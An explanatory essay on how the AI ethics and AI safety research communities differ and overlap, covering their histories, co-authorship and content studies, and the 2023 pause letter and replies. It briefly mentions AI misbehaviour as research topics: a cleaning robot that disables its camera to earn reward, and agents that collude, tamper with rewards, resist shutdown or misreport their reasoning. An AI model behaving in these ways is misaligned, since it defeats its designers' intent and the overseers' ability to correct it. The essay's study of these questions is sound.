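# Where the AI ethics and AI safety communities agree and where they really disagree

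## The two communities and how to tell a real dispute from a verbal one

The AI ethics and AI safety research communities both study how artificial intelligence can do harm and how to prevent it. AI ethics centres on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems already in use. AI safety centres on keeping increasingly capable AI under human control and preventing severe misuse. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), both grew into organised fields from the mid-2010s, as companies and governments began to adopt AI. Members of both want companies to take more care, but they have argued for years over whose problems deserve priority. The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, when ethics researchers were among the critics of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

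Much of the argument is about different kinds of harm. A present harm is one that AI systems are already doing to identifiable people, such as a job applicant whom a biased screening program rejects. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or losses in the billions. Existential risk is narrower, covering only the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. An AI-assisted attack that blacked out a country for a month would be catastrophic but not existential, because people would still be in charge afterwards. The distraction claim, which ethics researchers often make, is that attention to existential risk takes concern, money or lawmakers' time away from present harms.

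### Where AI ethics came from

Ethics researchers drew on older work in critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape one another. The field gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause harms that people could document. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) documented one of the best-known cases in *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so a program could score well on either while failing on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a collection balanced by gender and skin type and counted the errors for each group separately. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

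Cases like this raise the typical questions of AI ethics. Who is harmed by a system's errors? Can someone who is refused a loan by an algorithm find out why, and appeal? Who agreed to the use of their data? Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the two fields' literatures and found that concerns about the lack of any appeal against automated decisions, the management of workers by algorithm and the collection of data without consent appeared almost exclusively in ethics papers.

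The main AI ethics conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), where *Gender Shades* appeared in the first year, and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Both began in 2018 and publish peer-reviewed papers. Ethics researchers work in universities, in institutes such as AI Now, and in technology companies. Gebru was at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* came out, and in 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others.

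### Where AI safety came from

AI safety began with a worry about hypothetical future machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. For years most academics considered this a fringe concern.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned part of it into a programme of experiments. The paper was about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and its running example was an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). It has to tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone without asking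 a person every time, which is the problem of overseeing a machine with limited human attention. It must learn to mop without trying a wet mop on an electrical socket. Habits that are harmless in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

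Safety researchers still ask versions of these questions, such as whether a system pursues the goal its designers had in mind, whether people can correct it or shut it down, and whether it could help someone build a weapon. They have no peer-reviewed conference of their own, and much of their work appears as preprints, on company websites or on the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. One reason is that researchers who expect drastic change within a few years do not want to wait months for reviewers. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, which covers AI, describes a field that works mainly inside AI companies and at non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, with some university groups.

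Many of the field's donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. The largest, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer. Governments are now major funders too. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong history based on a table of 323 events, reports that public money overtook philanthropy in about 2023 and lists $159 million for the British government's institute alone. Its compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so the shift toward public money is more certain than its exact date.

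Shared ideas, as well as money, hold the safety community together. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace these ideas to effective altruism and the study of existential risk, and describe how members spread them through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. This helps explain why ethics researchers often dispute safety researchers' philosophy as well as their findings.

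### Why the labels are loose

The founding texts don't fit the stereotypes well. Amodei and colleagues expressed strong support for work on fairness and privacy, and listed both under "Related Problems in Safety". They also thought that talk of superintelligence tends to make discussion of accidents needlessly speculative, a complaint ethics researchers later made about safety researchers.

The term "AI safety" has two meanings, which is part of the trouble. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a broad definition that covers any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that definition, *Gender Shades* is safety research. They show that, in practice, people in the field often use the term for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias and privacy as marginal. They prefer the broad meaning and argue that the choice matters beyond terminology,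 because a field's boundary affects which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult.

But even the broad meaning of "safety" leaves out some of AI ethics. If an algorithm wrongly rejects someone, that person may deserve an explanation even if the explanation prevents no future harm. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others are also hard to restate as questions about reducing harm. Calling both fields "safety" would therefore not settle all their disagreements.

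"Ethics" is no more precise. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that longtermism, the view that people today have strong duties towards distant future generations, is a position in moral philosophy that many safety researchers hold. The use of these names also changes over time. In the essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a safety researcher recalls a colleague who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the colleague might have said the opposite. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend.) In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "Safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

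Plenty of researchers belong to both communities. Each field studies how to explain what a model is doing, how to learn what people value and how to stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classed 51% of authors with at least two relevant papers as "mixed", although most co-authorship stays on one side. The 51% is generous, because they sorted papers by keyword and a single term from the other field's list makes an author mixed. The two communities also share an organization, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through its 2026 conference. They avoided the two labels and asked whether each person's work was mainly technical (32), sociotechnical (26), about governance (25) or normative (10).

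Accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, belong to neither community. They think the greater danger is that caution and regulation will hold back the benefits of AI. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), writing from the safety side, regards ethics and safety researchers as natural allies against accelerationists. Some ethics researchers instead group safety researchers with the accelerationists, because both have roots in the same futurist movements.

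### Why "near-term against long-term" misleads

Many writers describe the split as one between near-term and long-term problems. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed that this distinction combines four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The answers can vary independently. For example, an algorithm in use today could entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such cases because they fit neither category.

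The phrase also leads people to answer arguments their opponents didn't make. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that the remaining disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to succeed.

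The phrase "long-term" has become even less accurate, because an event expected within a decade is not long-term in any ordinary sense. Häggström notes that in 2020 a leading forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years.

### A rule for sorting disagreements

If the labels and the timescale are poor guides, it is better to sort the disagreements themselves. They fall into five kinds, and a single dispute often involves several.

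| Kind | What the two sides differ about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What AI can do, or will do | Can today's models give real help to someone attacking a power grid? |
| Evaluative | Which harms matter most | Does a small chance of extinction outweigh certain discrimination now? |
| Allocation | Who gets money and attention | Should a public fund pay for studies of bias or for research on control? |
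| Authority | Who should decide | Should companies, regulators or the people affected set the pass mark for a test? |
| Verbal | What a word means | Is racial bias in a face classifier a "safety" problem? |

A dispute is substantive if it would lead the two sides to want different tests, legal duties or budgets, and rhetorical if it concerns words, motives or emphasis and leaves both sides asking for the same thing. Even a deep and real disagreement can make no difference to a particular law. Two people may differ completely on whether AI could ever escape human control, which Bristow and colleagues regard as one of the root differences between the communities, and still support the same inspection law for different reasons.

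People on both sides say that "AI companies must be regulated." Whether two speakers agree depends on which duties they mean, who companies would owe them to, and who would enforce them.

A safety researcher might want the developer of a frontier model to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aid a cyberattack. The developer would owe this duty to the public, since nobody knows in advance who the victims would be, and a national regulator with technical staff would enforce it. An ethics researcher might be thinking of an employer that screens applicants with AI. The employer would have to give rejected applicants its reasons and arrange a sociotechnical evaluation, which assesses the model together with the people and institutions that use it or are affected by it. The employer would owe these duties to each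 applicant, who could enforce them in court.

These duties are different, but a legislature could enact both, and each researcher could support the other's. So far they disagree at most about allocation, meaning which bill comes first. Suppose both also want a third-party audit, in which someone independent of the developer examines an AI system. If they would give the auditor the same access and powers, an argument over whether the audit serves "safety" or "accountability" is rhetorical.

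The dispute over open weights, by contrast, is substantive. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned, anyone can run and change the model. One speaker may want the law to restrict publication because nobody can recall a model afterwards. Another may want publication to stay free so that outsiders can study the model and small organisations can use it. No single rule gives both speakers what they want. They may disagree about the size of the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search, already make possible. If so, their dispute is at least partly factual, and better measurements could narrow it. If they agree on the size and still want different rules, the dispute is evaluative.

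People who agree on everything else can still disagree about who should enforce a duty. In the United States, two supporters of the same audit may disagree about preemption, in which a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws. In law, arguments about words are also often substantive. The European Union attaches duties to "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so an argument about what counts as systemic is also about what companies must do.

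The distraction claim also combines separate questions. Whether attention to extinction reduces attention to discrimination is a factual question that researchers can test. Deciding whether such a loss would be worth accepting requires a value judgment. The further charge that companies talk about extinction to distract people is about motive, and someone could accept or reject it without changing what they ask lawmakers to do.

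### What counts as evidence

The evidence comes from measurements of the research literature, public exchanges, surveys and experiments, technical papers, policy submissions and joint statements. The submissions and statements reveal the most about where the two communities agree and disagree in substance. People can call an opponent a doomsayer or a denier without committing themselves to anything, but those who write a submission on a draft law have to specify which companies should do what, and they can expect lawmakers to hold them to it.

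Even so, a signature is imperfect evidence of what someone wants. People drafting a joint statement drop demands that would put off signatories and choose words that each side can read in its own way. Some people sign a statement they only partly like because the alternative is no statement. Silence is even harder to interpret, since employers can limit what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's research papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people took on. A detailed submission that an organisation writes alone is therefore better evidence than a short statement with hundreds of names, especially when it asks for something the organisation's usual allies oppose.

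## What studies of papers and co-authors show

If ethics and safety researchers form two communities, they should seldom write papers together or discuss each other's work. Roytburg and Miller traced who writes with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at how often papers in one field address the other's positions. Both studies found a wide separation. It is less clear how much of this separation exceeds ordinary specialisation, or whether the two groups disagree much.

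### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. The twelve include FAccT and AIES, but most are general conferences on machine learning and language processing. The researchers kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a trial on hand-sorted papers, the safety keywords matched 41% of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics keywords matched 56% of theirs. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model judge whether each remaining paper was mainly about one of the two fields, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

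A paper's label depends on its share of safety keywords. One that matches two safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores two thirds and counts as mixed. Only a paper with no ethics keywords counts as pure safety. By this rule, 44.6% of the papers are pure safety, 45.9% are pure ethics and 9.5% are mixed. Each author gets a score in the same way, based on all their papers. Some keyword choices are debatable. For instance, "explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as pure safety.

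The main measure is homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people with the same label. In a hypothetical network of 100 links, 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each, so homophily is 83%. The figure for each field alone is lower because the 17 cross-field links are included in both fields' totals. Of the 64 links that involve a safety author, 47 stay within safety (73%), and of the 53 that involve an ethics author, 36 stay within ethics (68%). Roytburg and Miller found almost exactly these proportions, with homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

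A percentage like this means little without a baseline. Feng and Kirkley (2020), in *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Collaboration Networks*, studied 2,022 researchers who work on AI in education and found that 81% of co-author pairs shared a main discipline. But so did 75% of the pairs who had never worked together, because most people in the field were computer scientists. The safety and ethics communities are closer in size, so fewer pairs would match by chance. If the 100 links in the toy network were cut and their ends rejoined at random, about 51 would still join two researchers from the same community, far fewer than the 83 that do.

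The 83.1% is better read as the share of links between people who lean the same way, many of whom have published on both subjects, since about half of the authors in this network are mixed. It does not show that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused" on one field, as Roytburg and Miller describe it. Under their own rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would mean that at least one of them was not pure. Every link between the two fields must therefore involve a mixed author. The three percentages fit together if Roytburg and Miller counted each mixed author, for this purpose, on one side or the other.

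### How much of the separation is built in

A more basic problem is that co-authors share some of the papers that determine their labels. Two people who met by chance and wrote two papers on jailbreaking would both be labeled safety authors, and the link between them would count as evidence of insularity. A paper with ten authors creates 45 such links.

A toy calculation gives some idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose that every author has three papers, that a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and that each author takes the label of the majority of their papers. Two authors with no joint paper share a label half the time. With one joint paper they share it 62.5% of the time, with two 75% of the time, and with three they always share it. Homophily is well above one half here even though no one chooses co-authors by field.

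Roytburg and Miller compared their network with two randomised versions, known as null models. One kept the links but reassigned the labels at random, and the other kept each author's label and number of links but swapped the partners. Neither removes the built-in part, because both break the connection between a label and the joint papers it is based on. In the coin-toss world both would give about 50%, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the 62.5% or 75% revealed a preference. Shuffling labels is a sound test when the labels come from outside the papers. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) used it to study race in computer scientists' choice of co-authors, and race does not depend on what a person publishes.

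*Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applies a stricter test to a similar question, whether researchers prefer co-authors of their own gender, given that some subjects have far more women than others. The study took 252,413 papers from JSTOR, an archive of academic journals, kept each paper and its number of authors fixed, and reshuffled the authors, mostly within narrow subject areas. On a scale where 0 means no sorting by gender and 1 means complete sorting, the real papers scored 0.11 and the reshuffled ones 0.05, so nearly half of the apparent preference came from men and women working in different subjects.

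The same approach could work for safety and ethics if the researcher recalculated every author's label after each reshuffle, so that the comparison also included the built-in part. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much of the gap between 51% and 83% reflects whom people choose to work with. Part of that choice is specialisation, since people who study jailbreaks tend to write with each other.

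### Do a few people hold the two sides together?

The other headline result concerns bridges. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, then Ana and Carla are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains between safety authors and ethics authors, and counted how many pass through the best-connected people. The top 5% of authors sit on 88.1% of these chains. (Their abstract attributes the bridging to 5% of "papers", and Roytburg and Miller kept that wording in the July 2026 conference version, but the underlying figures rank authors.)

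This looks much less remarkable beside the null models, because a few prolific people hold most co-author networks together, whatever the subject. The top 5% appear in 86.4% of the chains when labels are shuffled and in 77.0% when partners are swapped.

Removing the 100 best-connected authors raises homophily to 85.8%, and removing the top 400 raises it to 90.7%, so well-connected authors supply more than their share of the links between the two communities. But 400 authors are about 9% of the network, which is more than a handful. Roytburg and Miller also argue that the bridges are unusually fragile, because the share of chains passing through the top 1% of authors drops from 58% to zero once 100 authors are removed, but that share also drops to zero in both null models.

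Their figures on distance suggest a modest gap between the two communities. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. At seven steps, the separation is no longer statistically significant.

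### Who discusses whom

Co-authorship records don't capture arguments between people who never write together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the content of papers. Their ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers that FAccT and AIES published from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier peer-reviewed collection and from work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

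An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, read the 3,536 papers whose full text was available and scored each from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Borrowing a technique from the other field does not count. Integration measures how far a paper brings both fields' concerns into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

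| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

One of the coexistence papers describes a public deliberation exercise to decide how a language model should behave. It combines a participatory method from ethics with an alignment goal from safety, and does not address the dispute between the fields. Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper on near-term and long-term problems is an example of bridging. Confrontational papers reject the other field's framing outright.

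The scores are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. They measured how closely their scores matched the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are not independent evidence that the model was right, because its reasons had influenced the revised scores. They also checked only 100 of the disengaged papers. If the model misplaced one disengaged paper in a hundred, about 34 more belong in the rare modes, which now hold 163.

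Even so, a disengagement rate of 95.4% is far too high to be a scoring error. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. A paper that proposes a better fairness metric and never mentions safety counts as disengaged, and so does one on training a robot to avoid collisions, though neither has any reason to discuss the other field. Some disengaged papers do mention the other field, but only in passing. They make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers.

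Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from ethics and 6 from safety. Among ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5% confront it, while 0.9% of safety papers that mention ethics confront it. One ethics paper calls worries about loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns". The examples from safety are milder and less concerned with priorities. One argues that machines need to be stable and safe but don't need to be moral agents, and another rebuts the claim that language models cannot hold beliefs.

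Academic custom may partly explain this asymmetry. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) searched some four million papers for sentences that cite other work and signal a disagreement. These made up 0.61% of citing sentences in the social sciences and humanities, compared with 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. FAccT and AIES publish many more social scientists, lawyers and philosophers than a typical safety laboratory does, so their papers probably contain more open criticism, whatever the target. Safety researchers may also voice their disagreements on LessWrong and social media, which the collection leaves out.

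### Few papers contest the other side's risks or remedies

The most important result on real disagreement is that the 163 papers in the three rare modes, which include the confrontational ones, seldom contest a risk or remedy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to list the risks and remedies central to each paper and record the paper's stance on each. A paper could endorse a risk as serious or a remedy as worthwhile, accept it with conditions, contest it or merely describe it. Of the 1,254 recorded stances, 70.89% endorse, 26.32% accept with conditions, 1.44% describe and 1.36% (about 17) contest.

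In these papers, ethics researchers almost never write that the dangers safety researchers study are imaginary, and safety researchers almost never write that audits and fairness rules are useless. One would expect to find such claims here if the researchers believed them, so their rarity supports the view that much of the disagreement is about emphasis and framing.

This is weaker support than it appears. No human checked the stances. Lamers and colleagues also found that open contradiction is rare in academic writing generally, although they counted sentences rather than stances, so the figures can't be compared directly. Most seriously, the coding can record a criticism as an endorsement. One of the coded risks is "misleading claims about AI capabilities and safety", which appears in 31% of the confrontational papers and in 10% or fewer of the others. An ethics paper that accuses safety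 researchers of exaggerating what AI can do may therefore be counted as endorsing a risk. The conditional stances could also include real disagreement, since "audits help only if regulators can act on them" and "release weights only after testing" are both conditional.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also grouped the coded risks and remedies into 15 themes and compared how often each came up. No theme differed significantly between ethics and safety papers, and only the theme of how open AI research and models should be differed significantly between the three modes. Coexistence and bridging papers often discuss openness in connection with misuse, while none of the 32 confrontational papers has malicious exploitation of AI as a central topic. This is a difference in what the papers discuss, so it does not prove that openness is what most divides the fields. With so few papers, the comparison could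 also have missed moderate differences on other themes. Still, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh place the central disagreement, over how much centralised control of AI is justified, under the openness theme.

### Which problems the fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted all 3,555 papers by the problems they address. One of them did this by hand from titles and abstracts, with no second coder. Both fields address several of the same problems, usually from different angles.

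| Shared problem | Typical ethics question | Typical safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Can the person affected understand and act on the explanation? | Can developers monitor and control what happens inside the model? |
| Poor benchmarks | Do the scores capture unfair outcomes? | Do the scores capture misuse and dangerous capabilities? |
| Undocumented training data | Where did the data come from, and is it legal? | What has the model memorised? |
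| Conditions that change after training | Does a fair system stay fair? | Does a reliable system stay reliable? |
| Gaps in governance | Who is liable? | Is the system dependable throughout its life? |
| Human values | Whose values should count? | How can a system learn them? |

Jailbreaking and other malicious use, long a safety subject, now appear in ethics papers as well. The fields overlap most directly on values. Moral reasoning is a topic in about 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. Bridging papers tend to apply a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values to train into a model. Confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) points to the same overlap. Its three annotators reviewed 790 papers and found 497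 about alignment, of which 291 addressed social aspects.

Other problems are studied almost entirely by one community. Nearly all the work on racial disparity, facial recognition, the environmental burden on poorer communities and the involvement of affected people in design is in ethics. Safety papers account for nearly all the research on AI agents that collude, tamper with their own rewards, improve themselves or give false accounts of their reasoning. This division can leave some people out of safety research. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a content analysis of six years of conference papers, found that safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers and overtook ethics, but that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities.

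The safety papers also focus less on catastrophe than their critics might expect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded "suboptimal modeling choices" 282 times across the collection, compared with 37 times for self-improving AI, 34 for agents that resist shutdown and 21 for the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

From the 163 engaged papers they propose five areas for joint work:

- **What evaluations establish.** About three quarters of the engaged papers in each field take up the evidence behind safety claims, and both fields doubt that current tests measure what they are supposed to.
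- **Safeguards that conflict.** Methods that reduce toxic output can bias a model against marginalised groups, and training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone.
- **Open models.** Safety papers study misuse and ethics papers study who has power and access, but technical work that joins the two is missing.
- **Many AI systems at once.** Systems that are safe individually may collude or fail together. Only six of the engaged papers discuss this.
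- **Public oversight of competition.** Papers from both fields largely agree that racing between developers undermines precautions. They differ on whether anyone can enforce cooperation.

### What counting papers leaves out

Both studies had to assign authors to communities in advance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted them by venue, so a safety researcher who publishes on alignment at AIES counts as an ethics author. Roytburg and Miller sorted them by keywords and excluded preprints, which removes much of the work that safety researchers never send to a conference. Neither study covers blog posts, company policies, reports by advocacy groups or submissions to lawmakers. This is a large omission for safety, which relies on web forums, and it also leaves out ethics reports from institutes like AI Now.

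Two fields can also be separate without disagreeing. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists rarely write papers together, but nobody concludes from this that they want different hospital regulations. Papers that attack the other field can still raise policy concerns that it shares. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discuss the need for public oversight with expertise and legal force, as do 13 of the 38 safety papers that try to bridge the fields, but only one of the 21 ethics papers that try to bridge them does.

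## Open letters and the replies they drew

Most of the public argument between the two communities takes place outside academic papers, in open letters, interviews and podcasts that mix demands with opinions about the other side. The 2023 exchange over pausing AI is a good case for separating the demands from the opinions, because each side stated its demands within ten days of the other.

### The pause letter and the reply

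The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, collected 31,810 signatures for its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not stop, it called on governments to make them. It proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Its proposals for lawmakers included new AI regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm.

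The letter contains no criticism of ethics researchers. Its first footnote cites an ethics paper in support, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell presented at FAccT in 2021. The paper criticised large language models for their environmental impact and biases, and compared them to parrots because they string words together without reference to meaning.

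The four answered on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and they wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They wanted companies to have to document and disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the harms they considered most pressing: exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

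| Demand | Pause letter | Reply | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | Endorses this by name | Yes |
| Liability | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for their products' output | Yes, in outline |
| Oversight bodies | New regulators dedicated to AI | Regulation, with no particular body in mind | Partly |
| Auditing | Outside experts audit safety protocols; certification | No specific proposal | Compatible |
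| Training data | No specific proposal | Companies document and disclose it | Reply only |
| Labour | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | Rules against exploiting workers | No |
| Tracking computing power | Yes | No | Letter only |
| Pause | Six months or more | Does not join the call | No |

The letter and the reply seem to conflict directly only on the pause, and even there the reply does not defend racing ahead. It calls the race "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run" and blames the profit motive for it. Mitchell's own complaint was practical. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that she found it unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

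The two sides differ more in their diagnoses than in their demands. The institute saw the danger in what the most capable systems might do once nobody could control them, while Bender, Gebru and their co-authors saw it in what companies were already doing. This difference affects whom a law would cover, and so which rule each side would choose if it could have only one. A program that ranks job applicants may be far weaker than GPT-4, so neither the pause nor the tracking of computing power would apply to it, but a duty to disclose training data could. Conversely, a laboratory could document its data perfectly and still train a model that the institute would want to stop.

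Most of the remarks about opponents come from the letter's critics. The reply criticizes the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" and describes the institute as longtermist. Mitchell told Reuters: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The complaint about omissions was partly fair. The letter asks whether machines should spread propaganda and take over all the jobs, but it never mentions bias or discrimination. The institute pointed to a separate page of questions and answers that mentions both and thanks the scholars who study them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that citing a paper meant only that its authors endorsed the particular sentence, and that Elon Musk, a major donor and signatory, did not help draft the letter.

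Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whom the letter also cites, fits neither camp neatly. She agreed with some of the letter but objected to its use of her research, in which she argues that AI can worsen existential dangers such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

The two sides also disagreed about who should have authority. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), which backed the DAIR reply, called for regulation based on people's rights and said that the industry should not set the values for these systems. The pause letter also called for regulators, but it gave the laboratories a large part in writing the safety protocols. Some signatories told interviewers that they had signed to hurry regulators along or to get the public's attention, so the letter's long list of signatures does not show how many people wanted the pause itself.

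### Two statements with almost no demands

Later in 2023, the executive committee of FAccT and more than 250 members of its community issued a one-paragraph statement. They noted that their research had long anticipated harms from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability", and they called on policymakers to "fully deploy" the field's existing tools for designing and auditing systems. The statement does not mention extinction, longtermism or the pause letter.

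The statement's signatures are more informative than its text because they come from both communities. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini signed. So did David Krueger and Andrew Critch, who had written together on AI as an existential danger to humanity, and Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody could control a superintelligence. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, also signed. According to VentureBeat, she shared the statement along with a working group's view that both present harms and uncertain risks "on the horizon" need urgent attention. The paragraph they all signed does not specify a test, a duty or a budget, so they had little to disagree about.

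The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 is shorter still. Its one sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), states that the aim was to make such concerns easier to voice and to "open up discussion".

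The sentence makes a claim about priorities but proposes no policy. It compares extinction with other disasters and doesn't rank it above discrimination, and the press release calls it "crucial" to address the harms people already feel. Critics nevertheless read it as ranking extinction above those harms. An article in Scientific American replied that wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography "are the real threat", and "not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". This is a dispute about whether the risk exists, and lawmakers could not tell from either text what to do differently.

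### Is talk of extinction marketing?

The executives' signatures revived the charge that companies promote extinction fears for their own benefit, which Gebru still makes. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She adds that they lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws, and calls the result regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

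The first of the two claims here is that the executives do not believe what they say, or say it mainly to sell products. The best reply is that Yudkowsky and Bostrom raised the worry before there were products to sell, and people with no obvious commercial interest share it now. A sales motive also would not make the worry false. Showing that the executives are insincere would require evidence that they think something different in private.

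The claim about regulatory capture doesn't require executives to be insincere, since an executive could fear extinction and still use that fear to get weak rules. It does require evidence from lobbying, such as submissions to lawmakers that show a company warning of catastrophe while opposing liability. Bristow and colleagues, who want the two communities to cooperate, accept a form of this claim, noting that companies can exploit stories about uncontrollable AI for financial gain whether or not the stories are true.

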